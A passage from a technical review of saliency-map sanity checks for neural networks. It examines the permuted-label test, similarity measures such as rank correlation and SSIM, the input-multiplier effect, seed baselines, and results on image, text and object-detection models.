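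$$\mathbb{E}[w] = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Sigma_w = \mathbb{E}[w w^T] \text{ is aligned with } \Sigma_x$$

The two matrices are aligned when every eigenspace of $\Sigma_x$ lies inside an eigenspace of $\Sigma_w$. If the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_x$ are all different, this means they have the same eigenvectors. The trained weights therefore vary along the same patterns as the images, even though the labels carried no information about the images.

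The proof relies on symmetry. For a principal component $v_i$, let $G$ be the operation that reverses the sign of a vector's component along $v_i$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

1. Applying $G$ to all the inputs and all the starting first-layer weights gives a situation exactly as likely as the original one. The labels do not disturb this, because they have nothing to do with the inputs.
2. The first layer uses the inputs only through the products $\langle w, x \rangle$, and $\langle Gw, Gx \rangle = \langle w, x \rangle$. The network therefore produces the same outputs and the same loss as before.
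3. Each step of gradient descent then changes the reversed weights in the same way as the original ones, only reversed. Training ends at $Gw$ instead of $w$.
4. After training, $Gw$ is therefore as likely as $w$. For any other component $v_j$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\langle w, v_i\rangle\langle w, v_j\rangle] = -\mathbb{E}[\langle w, v_i\rangle\langle w, v_j\rangle] = 0$$

The weights along different principal components of the images are uncorrelated, so those components are eigenvectors of $\Sigma_w$. The full proof uses every rotation and reflection that preserves $\Sigma_x$ to cover repeated eigenvalues. With true labels the argument fails at the first step, because reversing a pattern in the images would change how the images relate to their classes.

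Maennel and colleagues draw labels independently, but their proof treats the labels as fixed, so it should also cover permuted labels, where the class counts are fixed. The result holds regardless of the number of classes, the learning rate and the later layers. Momentum and ordinary weight decay also preserve the symmetry. Maennel and colleagues list the training algorithm Adam as preserving it too, but standard Adam scales each weight separately and so does not seem to meet their condition that training must not depend on the coordinate system.

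The proposition describes an average over many training runs, or a single run of an infinitely wide network, so it does not imply that two networks end up with the same filters. Because photographs do not follow a normal distribution and the patches that a convolutional filter sees overlap, the researchers checked the result on real images. They trained a small convolutional network with 256 filters on CIFAR10 and measured the misalignment between the covariance of the filters and that of the image patches. It stayed very small throughout training compared with the misalignment to a randomly chosen set of directions. In a separate experiment with 70 networks trained on random labels, the principal components of the filters visibly resembled those of the images, although individual filters did not.

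The small network showed the same alignment when it trained on real labels. Maennel and colleagues explain that this happens because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels is nearly independent of the label. A patch of plain blue, for example, could come from a photograph of a ship, an aeroplane or a bird. They also plotted the spread of the weights along each pattern against the spread of the images along it. The curve rose and then fell for both kinds of label.

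The explanation does not extend to a multilayer perceptron, one of the two architectures that Adebayo and colleagues tested. Each first-layer unit receives the whole digit, which carries a lot of information about the label. The proposition still gives reason to expect alignment in the permuted-label perceptron, but there is less reason to expect it in the true-label one.

### What carries over to new images

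To test whether this structure is useful, Maennel and colleagues pre-trained VGG16, a deeper convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with random labels from five classes. They then replaced its output layer and continued training on 25,000 other CIFAR10 images. They also restored each layer's weights to their original overall size, because larger weights alone can change the speed of training.

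The pre-trained network learned the second set faster than a network that started from fresh random weights, whether the second set had real labels or new random ones. Both the images and the labels were new, so memorized pairs could not have helped, and the network must have learned something about CIFAR10 images in general. However, final test accuracy on real labels was lower with pre-training than without it.

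In a further experiment, the researchers computed starting filters for a network with three convolutional layers directly from the covariance of the images, one layer at a time, without any labels. After 100 training steps with real labels, the network reached 40 per cent test accuracy, compared with 31 per cent from ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps the figures were 56 and 53 per cent. The network performed as well as one whose convolutional layers had been pre-trained on random labels. Pre-training on random labels therefore seems to have helped these layers mainly by getting them to learn the statistics of the images.

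When Maennel and colleagues pre-trained VGG16 with 50 random classes and a different scale of starting weights, it learned the second task more slowly than a network trained from scratch. Many of its units had specialised so much on the first task that they stopped responding soon after the switch. This effect was stronger in later layers. In a simpler network, extra width reduced the harm.

### What the two models share

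The true-label and permuted-label models can probably share structure in their early layers, at least when they are convolutional. The permuted-label model has therefore learned some structure, unlike a random-weight model, whose first-layer weights usually start with no preference for any pattern.

Shared first-layer structure can show up in a gradient map. By the chain rule, the gradient of a class score is a weighted sum of first-layer weight vectors:

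$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = \sum_k \delta_k(x)\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight vector of unit $k$, and $\delta_k(x)$ is the signal that backpropagation returns to that unit from the layers above. In a convolutional network, the sum includes a copy of each filter at every position. If both models use filters with a similar covariance, their maps may have a similar texture even when the signals $\delta_k$ are unrelated. Some similarity between the maps would then be accurate, since the models' filters really are similar. This doesn't settle whether the same features could be used both to memorize images and to classify them. Grad-CAM maps should be less likely to show this resemblance, because Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where features should be more specialised.

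The two models' gradient maps can also differ for a reason unrelated to labels. Many pixels near the edge of MNIST images are black in every training example. If black is coded as 0, training never updates a perceptron's weights for those pixels, because the update is proportional to the pixel's value. Without weight decay, these weights keep their random starting values in both models. The gradient maps will then differ at the edges whenever the two models started from different random weights.

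### Recent work on memorization

Newer research suggests that the true-label model memorizes more than the contrast between the two models implies. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet with its true labels. They also gave each training image a fixed random label from a set of 100,000 and trained a single extra layer, the head, to predict that label from the network's internal representation. Training on the random labels changed only the head.

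By the end of training, the head predicted about 70 per cent of the random labels. A head trained on the representations of an untrained network failed, so the head's capacity alone does not explain the result. Becker and colleagues then attached a head after each layer. Accuracy was close to zero after the first layer and rose with depth.

This agrees with the earlier finding that specialization increases in later layers, and extends it to a large model trained on real labels. It also makes it harder to say that the true-label model learned while the permuted-label model memorized. Both may contain information about individual training images, although only the true-label model has learned a relationship that holds for new images. Like any probe, a head shows that a representation contains information, but the classifier may not use that information to choose a class.

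Memorization can help a network trained on real labels. Becker and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged the network from keeping information the head could use. This lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer examples, but raised it on ImageNet by up to 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5 per cent. When they applied the penalty only to the last layer, some of the memorization moved to earlier layers.

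The middle layers still differ between the two kinds of training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a layer's weights use. The rank was low with true labels and much higher with random ones. The inner layers also became aligned with one another in both cases, but this alignment lasted with true labels and vanished with random ones as training continued. This differs from the alignment between first-layer weights and images that Maennel and colleagues describe, so the two results do not conflict.

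Models trained on permuted labels also differ from one another. Gu and Tresp generated images that strongly activated each class output in one network, then compared how other networks responded to them. Networks trained on true labels responded very similarly, even with different starting weights, sizes or architectures, but those trained on the same random labels responded very differently, even when only their starting weights differed.

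*Memorization in image classification* (2026) shows that networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on unseen ones. Another training run with the same shuffled labels might therefore give noticeably different saliency maps for the test images.

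## When two saliency maps count as similar

The maps of a true-label model and a permuted-label model almost never match exactly, so the test needs a measure of similarity and a rough expected value for it. Adebayo and colleagues inspected maps by eye and used four numerical measures: Spearman rank correlation of the signed scores, Spearman rank correlation of their absolute values, the structural similarity index (SSIM), and the correlation of histograms of gradients. They computed the last two only for ImageNet maps, because those measures suit natural photographs better than digits or clothing. The label test did not use ImageNet, so its results come only from rank correlation and visual inspection.

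### Rank correlation

Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps place the pixels. The lowest score gets rank 1, the next lowest rank 2, and so on, and tied scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. If pixel $i$ has rank $r_i$ in one map and $s_i$ in the other, and $\bar{r}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the average ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2 \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

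The rank correlation between two saliency maps is 1 if they rank the pixels in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The signed version ranks the scores from most negative to most positive. The absolute version drops the signs first, so −0.6 and 0.6 count as equally important. If every score in a map changed sign, the new map would have a signed correlation of −1 with the old one and an absolute correlation of 1.

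Both versions compare only the order of the scores. They do not account for where the pixels are, since rearranging the pixels of both maps in the same way leaves the correlation unchanged. A map made of thin lines would look the same to a person if it were shifted one pixel to the left, but its rank correlation with the original could be low. Every pixel counts equally, so in a large image the order of thousands of unimportant background pixels can outweigh the order of the few that matter.

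### SSIM and histograms of gradients

SSIM does take account of position. It compares small patches at the same place in two maps, $A$ and $B$, and then averages over all the patches. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula for one patch:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2 m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \cdot \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

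Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average scores in the patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, which is large when the two patches have high and low scores in the same places. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the possible range of the scores. The first fraction compares brightness and the second compares contrast and structure. Adebayo and colleagues used patches of 5 by 5 pixels.

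Researchers often choose SSIM because it is meant to match human judgement. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* (2026) gives this as SSIM's advantage over simple error measures, and uses it to compare Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays with maps from networks with randomized weights. But if every score in a patch is zero in both maps, both fractions equal 1 and SSIM counts the patch as a perfect match. This is more likely with MNIST images, which are mostly blank, than with photographs, which have few entirely blank patches.

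SSIM also rewards noise with a low score. Binder and colleagues prove that if the patch means are fixed and the expected covariance is not negative, the expected absolute SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. That minimum is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

which is close to zero when the scores vary a lot. A method that returned pure noise would therefore appear highly sensitive to any change in the model. Gradients in ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, so a low SSIM between two gradient maps could reflect the noise as much as the change in the models.

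Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that rank correlation has the same weakness. They also tested how much the noise matters when trained weights are replaced by random ones. Averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image greatly raised the SSIM between gradient maps from before and after randomization, but barely changed it for Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap between any two methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Therefore, the noise that averaging can remove explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

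The gradients in a histogram of gradients are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the saliency map, not gradients of the network. The procedure divides the map into cells, here 16 by 16 pixels, and records for each cell how much of the change in brightness runs in each direction. It then calculates the Pearson correlation between the two maps' lists of values. The result depends on the direction of lines and edges, but not on their exact position within a cell. The version in the software library that Adebayo and colleagues used also treats opposite directions as the same, so reversing the sign of every saliency score in a map makes no difference.

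### Judging by eye

Whether two maps look similar depends on how their scores are drawn. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to a range from −1 to 1 and drew it twice, once with absolute values and once with different colours for positive and negative scores. They acknowledge that scaling can hide properties such as the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

Scaling by the largest and smallest scores also gives a few extreme pixels a lot of influence. One very high score makes the rest of the map look dark. Binder and colleagues instead divide the scores by the square root of their average squared value, which depends on all the pixels.

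Viewers also notice the outline of a familiar object more readily than a change in the scores inside it. This makes visual comparison especially unreliable for methods that multiply by the input, because the multiplication puts the outline into the map.

### The input multiplier

A linear model shows the effect most simply. If $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ for every image. The gradient is also constant along the path that Integrated Gradients uses, so

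$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = w, \qquad E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

Adebayo and colleagues give $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w/2$ for Integrated Gradients. The factor of 1/2 comes from an $\alpha$ inside the integral, which does not belong there if the gradient is taken at each point on the path. By completeness, the scores should add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x}) = w \cdot (x - \bar{x})$, but theirs add up to half of that. Halving every score does not change their ranks or the rescaled map, so the error does not affect the argument.

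Retraining on permuted labels replaces $w$ with other weights. The gradient map changes completely if the new weights are unrelated to the old ones, but the Integrated Gradients map still contains the factor $x - \bar{x}$, which is the same for both models. With a black baseline coded as 0, every black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the labels were, and brighter pixels tend to get larger scores. Adebayo and colleagues illustrated this by multiplying an image by two random vectors, in place of two gradients, and comparing the products. They concluded that the image dominates the result, especially when most of its pixels are zero.

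Black pixels have a surprisingly large effect on the absolute rank correlation. They share the lowest rank in both maps, and all the other pixels rank above them in both maps, so the maps agree on this division. Suppose that a share $z$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps, that no other pixel scores exactly zero, and that the absolute correlation among the other pixels is $r$. For a large image, the correlation over all the pixels is then about

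$$\rho \approx \frac{3z + r(1 - z)^2}{3z + (1 - z)^2}$$

If the same half of the pixels are zero in both maps and the scores of the rest are unrelated, the rank correlation is 0.86. About 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, which raises the figure to 0.98. Even if the two maps ranked the digit's pixels in opposite orders, the correlation would be 0.97. An absolute correlation of 0.98 for Integrated Gradients on MNIST is therefore what two maps would produce if their scores within the digit were unrelated, although it looks like a near-perfect match.

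The plain gradient has no such floor, and black pixels can lower its correlation. In a perceptron trained without weight decay, the gradients at pixels that are always black still depend on the random starting weights, so two models' gradients can differ there even if both models learned the same thing. Comparing the gradient with Integrated Gradients over all pixels then exaggerates the difference between the methods, because black pixels lower the correlation for the first and raise it for the second.

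### A worked example

The following example has eight pixels, four of them black, and two linear models with weights invented for illustration. The last two columns give gradient times input, which equals Integrated Gradients here because the baseline is zero.

| Pixel | Input | True-label weight | Permuted-label weight | True-label product | Permuted-label product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |
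| 2 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| 6 | 0.6 | −0.50 | −0.70 | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −0.60 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.80 |

For the absolute correlation of the products, the four zeros share ranks 1 to 4 and get 2.5 each. Pixels 5 to 8 have ranks 6, 5, 8 and 7 in the true-label map and 5, 6, 7 and 8 in the permuted-label map. The average rank is 4.5. Subtracting it and applying the formula gives

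$$\rho = \frac{4 \times (-2)^2 + 1.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 + 3.5 \times 2.5 + 2.5 \times 3.5}{37} = \frac{35}{37} \approx 0.95$$

The four black pixels contribute 16 of the 35 in the numerator. When the signs are kept, the zeros move to the middle of the ranking and contribute nothing. Pixels 5 to 8 then rank 7, 2, 8 and 1 in the true-label map and 2, 1, 7 and 8 in the permuted-label map, so the correlation is −1/37, or about −0.03.

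The same calculation for the weights alone, and for only the four pixels that are not black, gives these values:

| Scores | Comparison | All eight pixels | Four nonzero pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Absolute | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | Signed | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Gradient | Absolute | 0.12 | −0.60 |
| Gradient | Signed | −0.33 | −0.40 |

The rows for the gradient and gradient times input come from the same two models and differ only in the multiplication by the image. Yet a researcher who looked only at the absolute correlation over all pixels would conclude that the gradient changed with the labels and that gradient times input did not. On the four nonzero pixels, multiplying by the image raises the absolute correlation from −0.60 to 0.60, because pixels 7 and 8 are bright enough to rank highest in both maps. Four pixels are too few to support a general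 estimate, since two random orders of four items have a correlation of 0.60 or more about one time in five.

### Sundararajan and Taly's reply

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a short workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), reported that networks with random weights produced much the same maps as trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the researchers who proposed Integrated Gradients, replied in a note that this finding depended on ignoring the signs of the scores and including pixels that get a zero score because of the baseline. They raised these problems before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) appeared in its final form.

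They tested the argument with Integrated Gradients on 50 MNIST images, replacing a trained network's weights with random ones layer by layer from the output. The correlation of absolute values over all pixels stayed near 1. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero. With absolute values over only the nonzero pixels, it fell sharply when the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4.

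Sundararajan and Taly attribute the remaining 0.4 to the input multiplier. They multiplied images by pairs of random vectors, as in the experiment above, and found an average absolute correlation of 0.424 on the nonzero pixels. Brighter pixels in a handwritten digit tend to rank higher in both products. Two unrelated models would therefore produce a value of about 0.4, so zero is the wrong reference point for this measure.

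The worked example is consistent with both of their points. Keeping the signs lowers the correlation from 0.95 to −0.03, while removing the black pixels lowers it only to 0.60. Much of the similarity remains after the black pixels are removed, as it did in their experiment, and the example shows that this remainder can come entirely from the multiplier. Their experiment randomized weights and used one method and one dataset, but shared zeros affect the correlation in the same way when labels are permuted.

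They also objected to how the maps were drawn. When they drew positive and negative scores separately, parts of an "8" switched from positive to negative as the weights became random, and whole strokes broke into disconnected pieces. The scores' total also fell towards zero, because the randomized network no longer gave the original class a high score. Scaling each picture to the full range of brightness hides this fall.

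The reply shows that Integrated Gradients scores depend on the model, but not that a user can see the dependence. Many tools display only absolute values, and for their users the absolute comparison is the right one. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people use the pictures rather than the numbers and that the display of scores needs more work. They also say that they have not shown saliency methods to be trustworthy. In the final version of their 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues report rank correlations both with and without signs, and they treat the disagreement between the two as a finding in itself.

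Removing the black pixels also has a drawback, because the comparison would then miss any effect of the labels on those pixels. The blank centre of a 0, for example, helps to distinguish it from an 8, and a gradient map can show that the model responds to it. For gradient maps, it seems best to report the comparison both with and without black pixels. For Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, it seems best to use only nonzero pixels, since the scores at black pixels are zero by construction.

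### Calibration against random masks

Adebayo and colleagues checked what values their similarity measures give for unrelated maps. They compared the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps of 50 ImageNet images with masks of random numbers, and compared random masks with one another. The average similarities were all within 0.005 of zero, except that the histogram measure gave 0.078 for two masks drawn from a uniform distribution. A value well above zero is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the measure.

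This calibration sets the bottom of the scale using maps with nothing in common, but a true-label map and a permuted-label map share the image and usually the architecture. Comparing Integrated Gradients with a random mask, which shares neither, gives a similarity of almost zero, whereas two random vectors multiplied by the same MNIST image gave 0.424 even without the black pixels. Photographs also have far fewer zero pixels than digits, so values from ImageNet do not carry over to the datasets in the label test.

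The calibration does not measure the top of the scale. A similarity of 1 means identical maps, but two separate training runs are unlikely to produce them, even if both use the true labels. The relevant comparison is the seed baseline, the similarity between maps of two true-label models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data.

### How much maps vary between training runs

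Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured this variation. In one experiment they trained 30 copies of the network ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with different random starting weights. The copies were about equally good, with accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent. For each image the researchers computed the average map $\mu$ over all the copies and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and then a signal-to-noise ratio:

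$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the part of the map that varies between training runs is larger than the part the runs share. For gradient maps, the average ratio was 0.59. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.59 across the three architectures and two datasets in the main comparison.

The ratio is not itself a similarity between two maps, but it gives a rough estimate of one. Cosine similarity multiplies two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both maps. If each map is the shared average plus independent variation, then the similarity between two runs should be about

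$$\cos(A, B) \approx \frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1 + \text{SNR}^2}$$

The table gives the ratios for ResNet18 and the similarity they imply on Imagenette.

| Method | SNR, CIFAR10 | SNR, Imagenette | Implied cosine similarity, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.742 | 0.695 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad (applied to Integrated Gradients) | 0.789 | 0.681 | 0.32 |
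| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.593 | 2.363 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.112 | 1.171 | 0.58 |

These are estimates from averages over many images, not rank correlations. Grad-CAM's similarity is also higher partly because its scores are never negative, and even unrelated non-negative maps have a cosine similarity above zero. But the differences are large. Retraining on the true labels would reduce the cosine similarity between gradient maps to only slightly above 0.2, so a researcher who measured 0.2 after permuting the labels could overestimate the effect of the permutation. For last-layer Grad-CAM, 0.2 would be far below the similarity after retraining alone.

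The variation also depends on the network, so a researcher cannot take a seed baseline from someone else's experiment. In small networks trained on Fashion MNIST, Woerl and colleagues found that extra filters raised the ratio and extra layers lowered it. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling, which make the network nonlinear, lowered it sharply. The order of the training data also contributes to the variation, since giving every ResNet18 the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830.

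There is some evidence that the random seed affects saliency maps for MNIST, the dataset in the original label test. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) trained convolutional networks that differed only in their random seeds and made maps with SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution by altering the input. A simple classifier could tell which of two networks a map came from with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. With Integrated Gradients, its accuracy was 100 per cent. The experiment does not measure how much the seed changes the maps. A classifier can rely on a small but consistent difference, so the maps may still have ranked the pixels in similar orders.

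When training data is scarce, changing the random seed can alter saliency results more than changing which sample is left out of training. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) gives an example from research on coral heat stress, in which gradient saliency was used to select the most important biological measurements. When only the seed changed, the selections overlapped no more than random ones, with a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the starting weights stayed the same and each run left out a different sample, the index was 0.13 to 0.30.

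Saliency maps that differ between seeds can still be correct, because two networks can reach the same accuracy with different features, and a faithful method should then give different maps. Watson and colleagues found that the middle layers of their MNIST networks differed considerably between seeds while the final layers were similar, which suggests that the networks worked differently.

### Adding a seed baseline to the test

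A seed baseline measures how similar the saliency maps are between two models trained on the true labels with different random seeds. The effect of the labels is then that similarity minus the similarity between the first model's maps and those of a model trained on permuted labels.

Using the similarity between two true-label models as a baseline also deals with most of the problem of noise. A method that returned random numbers for every model would pass the original test, since its maps for the true-label and permuted-label models would be unrelated. But its maps for two true-label models would be just as unrelated, so the difference between the two similarities would be zero. Even a high absolute correlation, such as 0.98 for Integrated Gradients on MNIST, could be a real drop if two true-label models reached 0.995.

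The idea has a precedent in research on attention, the weights that some language models assign to the words of an input. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained eight more models with different seeds to measure how much attention weights normally vary. They wanted to judge whether weights that other researchers had deliberately altered were unusually different from the originals. The weights hardly changed with the seed on one dataset, but on another they varied a good deal for one of the classes, which made the altered weights seem less unusual. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats variation between seeds as a known property of saliency maps and therefore repeats its main analysis with several seeds.

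A similarity score from the label test means little without a baseline. *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* (2025) applies the test to a model that predicts patients' survival from clinical reports. The average cosine similarity between attention maps from true and permuted labels was 0.578, with a standard deviation of 0.138, which the paper interprets as a relatively substantial difference. The difference might be substantial if maps from two models trained on the true survival times have a similarity of 0.9. But attention weights are normally positive, and two unrelated lists of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Whether 0.578 is high or low depends on how the weights are distributed and how much they vary between runs.

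Apart from the labels, the second true-label model must differ from the reference in the same ways as the permuted-label model. If the permuted-label model starts from new random weights, the second true-label model must as well. Otherwise the baseline similarity will be too high, and the effect of a new seed will look like an effect of the labels. One extra model gives only one baseline value, so several are better, particularly for plain gradients, where the expected similarity is low.

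## What the experiments found

Adebayo and colleagues ran the first label tests in 2018, on four pairs of true-label and permuted-label models. Other researchers have since tried the test or variants of it on text, object detection, ImageNet photographs and molecules. Few of these experiments had a seed baseline, so most results combine the effect of the labels with the effect of training a second network.

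### The 2018 experiment

The four pairs came from two architectures, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The multilayer perceptron had hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units. It had about 5.7 million parameters, or 95 per MNIST training image, so it had plenty of capacity to memorize permuted labels.

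Adebayo and colleagues show the rank correlations between the two models' maps in bar charts, without exact values, and describe the maps themselves in words.

Gradient maps changed substantially, with or without SmoothGrad. A method that depends on the labels should produce this result, but gradient maps also vary a lot between training runs on the same labels. In the perceptron, some of the change may also come from pixels that are always black. Without weight decay, the weights on those pixels keep their random starting values, and Adebayo and colleagues mention weight decay only for the convolutional network.

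Grad-CAM maps also changed, and the highlighted areas became more disconnected. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, so this result comes only from the convolutional network. It is probably better evidence than the gradient result that the labels affect the maps, because Woerl and colleagues found that last-layer Grad-CAM maps varied much less between training runs than gradient maps did.

The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly when the network was trained on permuted labels, but they still highlighted parts of the image that a viewer would find plausible. In Adebayo and colleagues' example of a handwritten 0, the map still gives positive scores to most of the digit.

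Permuting the training labels mainly changed the signs of the scores from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The digit's shape remained clearly visible because both methods multiply by the input. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero, but it also appeared on Fashion MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst relying on the pictures alone could mistake the permuted-label maps for legitimate explanations.

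Visual and numerical comparisons differ most for these last two methods. Their absolute-value maps show the same 0 whether the model was trained on true or permuted labels, but the signed rank correlation falls when scores change sign. The absolute rank correlation is consistent with the visual similarity, but on MNIST the shared black background inflates it. Neither the visual similarity nor the absolute correlation is therefore good evidence that these methods ignore the labels.

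### How strong the verdict on Guided Backpropagation is

In their list of contributions, Adebayo and colleagues write that gradients and Grad-CAM pass the sanity checks while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. That summary combines the label test with a companion test that randomizes the network's weights. Randomizing the weights did not change the maps from Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM, no matter how much of the network was randomized. Permuting the labels did change the Guided Backpropagation maps. The paper's discussion of the label results does not mention Guided Grad-CAM.

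The evidence that Guided Backpropagation ignores the labels is therefore weaker than the evidence that it ignores the weights. In the label test, its maps still look convincing when the network has learned nothing general about digits. This is a reason to distrust the maps, but it does not show that they stay the same when the labels are permuted.

Later papers have often left out this distinction. For example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) summarises the 2018 results as showing that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail both tests.

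### Integrated Gradients without the input multiplier

If the input multiplier keeps the digit visible, then removing it should make the digit disappear. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tried this on MNIST. They compared ordinary Integrated Gradients, which they call the global version, with a local version that leaves out the factor $x - \bar{x}$:

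$$E_{\text{local}}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

The local map is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the image. When the model was trained on random labels, the global maps still showed the digit, but the local maps looked random and contained almost no trace of it. Adding SmoothGrad did not change this.

The experiment supports the view that the multiplier is responsible. Wherever a pixel differs from the baseline, dividing the global score by $x - \bar{x}$ gives the local score, so on the digit itself the two maps contain the same information about the network. Someone who looks only at the pictures would still pass one version and fail the other, which shows how much a verdict can depend on presentation.

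A drawback of the local version is that its scores no longer add up to the change in the class score. They measure sensitivity rather than contribution. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at both versions to see how much of a map's structure comes from the input, which seems more useful than choosing one based on this test.

The evidence Kokhlikyan and colleagues give for this comparison is a few pictures, without similarity scores. They also do not report how well the MNIST network fitted its random labels. They did measure similarity when they randomized the weights of an Inception network, and the SSIM for the local version was about half that for the global one.

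### A sentiment classifier

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the label test on text. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large amount of text, on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated Gradients scores each number in the embedding, and the researchers added these scores to get one score per token.

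The maps from the true-label model and the random-label model looked clearly different, and the multiplier did not preserve a familiar shape, although it had for images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues give two reasons for a similar result with random weights. An embedding has no visible structure for the multiplier to copy, and positive and negative scores tend to cancel when summed. Both reasons should apply equally to permuted labels.

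The researchers then checked both sets of explanations with two other measures. Infidelity compares the change in output predicted from the scores with the actual change when the input is disturbed. Max-sensitivity measures how much the scores can change when the input changes slightly. Neither measure changed much between the models. Both evaluate an explanation against the model it came from, and an accurate method should be able to describe a network that memorized permuted labels about as well as one that learned to recognise sentiment. Infidelity and max-sensitivity therefore cannot replace the label test, which compares explanations across two models.

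It is unclear how much of the difference between the BERT maps came from the labels. Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe fine-tuning BERT with a software library's default settings but do not report the training accuracy on random labels. Networks usually need more passes through the data to memorize random labels than to learn real ones, so the model trained on random labels may not have fitted them. With two classes of similar size, it would still have got about half of them right by chance. If it did not fit the labels, the comparison would be between maps from a trained classifier and maps from one that had barely learned anything.

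Different random seeds could also account for part of the difference. Earlier work found that retraining a transformer such as BERT on the same data with different randomness can produce very different explanations. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, found that the strength of this effect depended slightly on the syntactic context, more on the classes and most on the task. A seed baseline from one text-classification task may therefore be misleading for another.

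If the classifiers trained on true and permuted labels both start from the same pre-trained BERT, they share what it learned about language, so the label test examines only the effect of fine-tuning. Some similarity between their saliency maps would then accurately reflect what the models share, just as two convolutional networks with similar filters can have gradient maps with a similar texture.

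### An object detector

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and assigns the object a class. A saliency method can explain either the class or one of the box's coordinates. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on an SSD detector built on a VGG16 network. They used sonar images of marine debris, such as chains and drink cartons.

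The researchers gave the objects random classes and added random noise to the coordinates of their boxes. They then trained the detector until it reached 80 per cent mean average precision on the training set. This measure combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by its box and the target box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The 80 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 95 per cent accuracy threshold for classifiers, because a detector can get the box wrong as well as the class.

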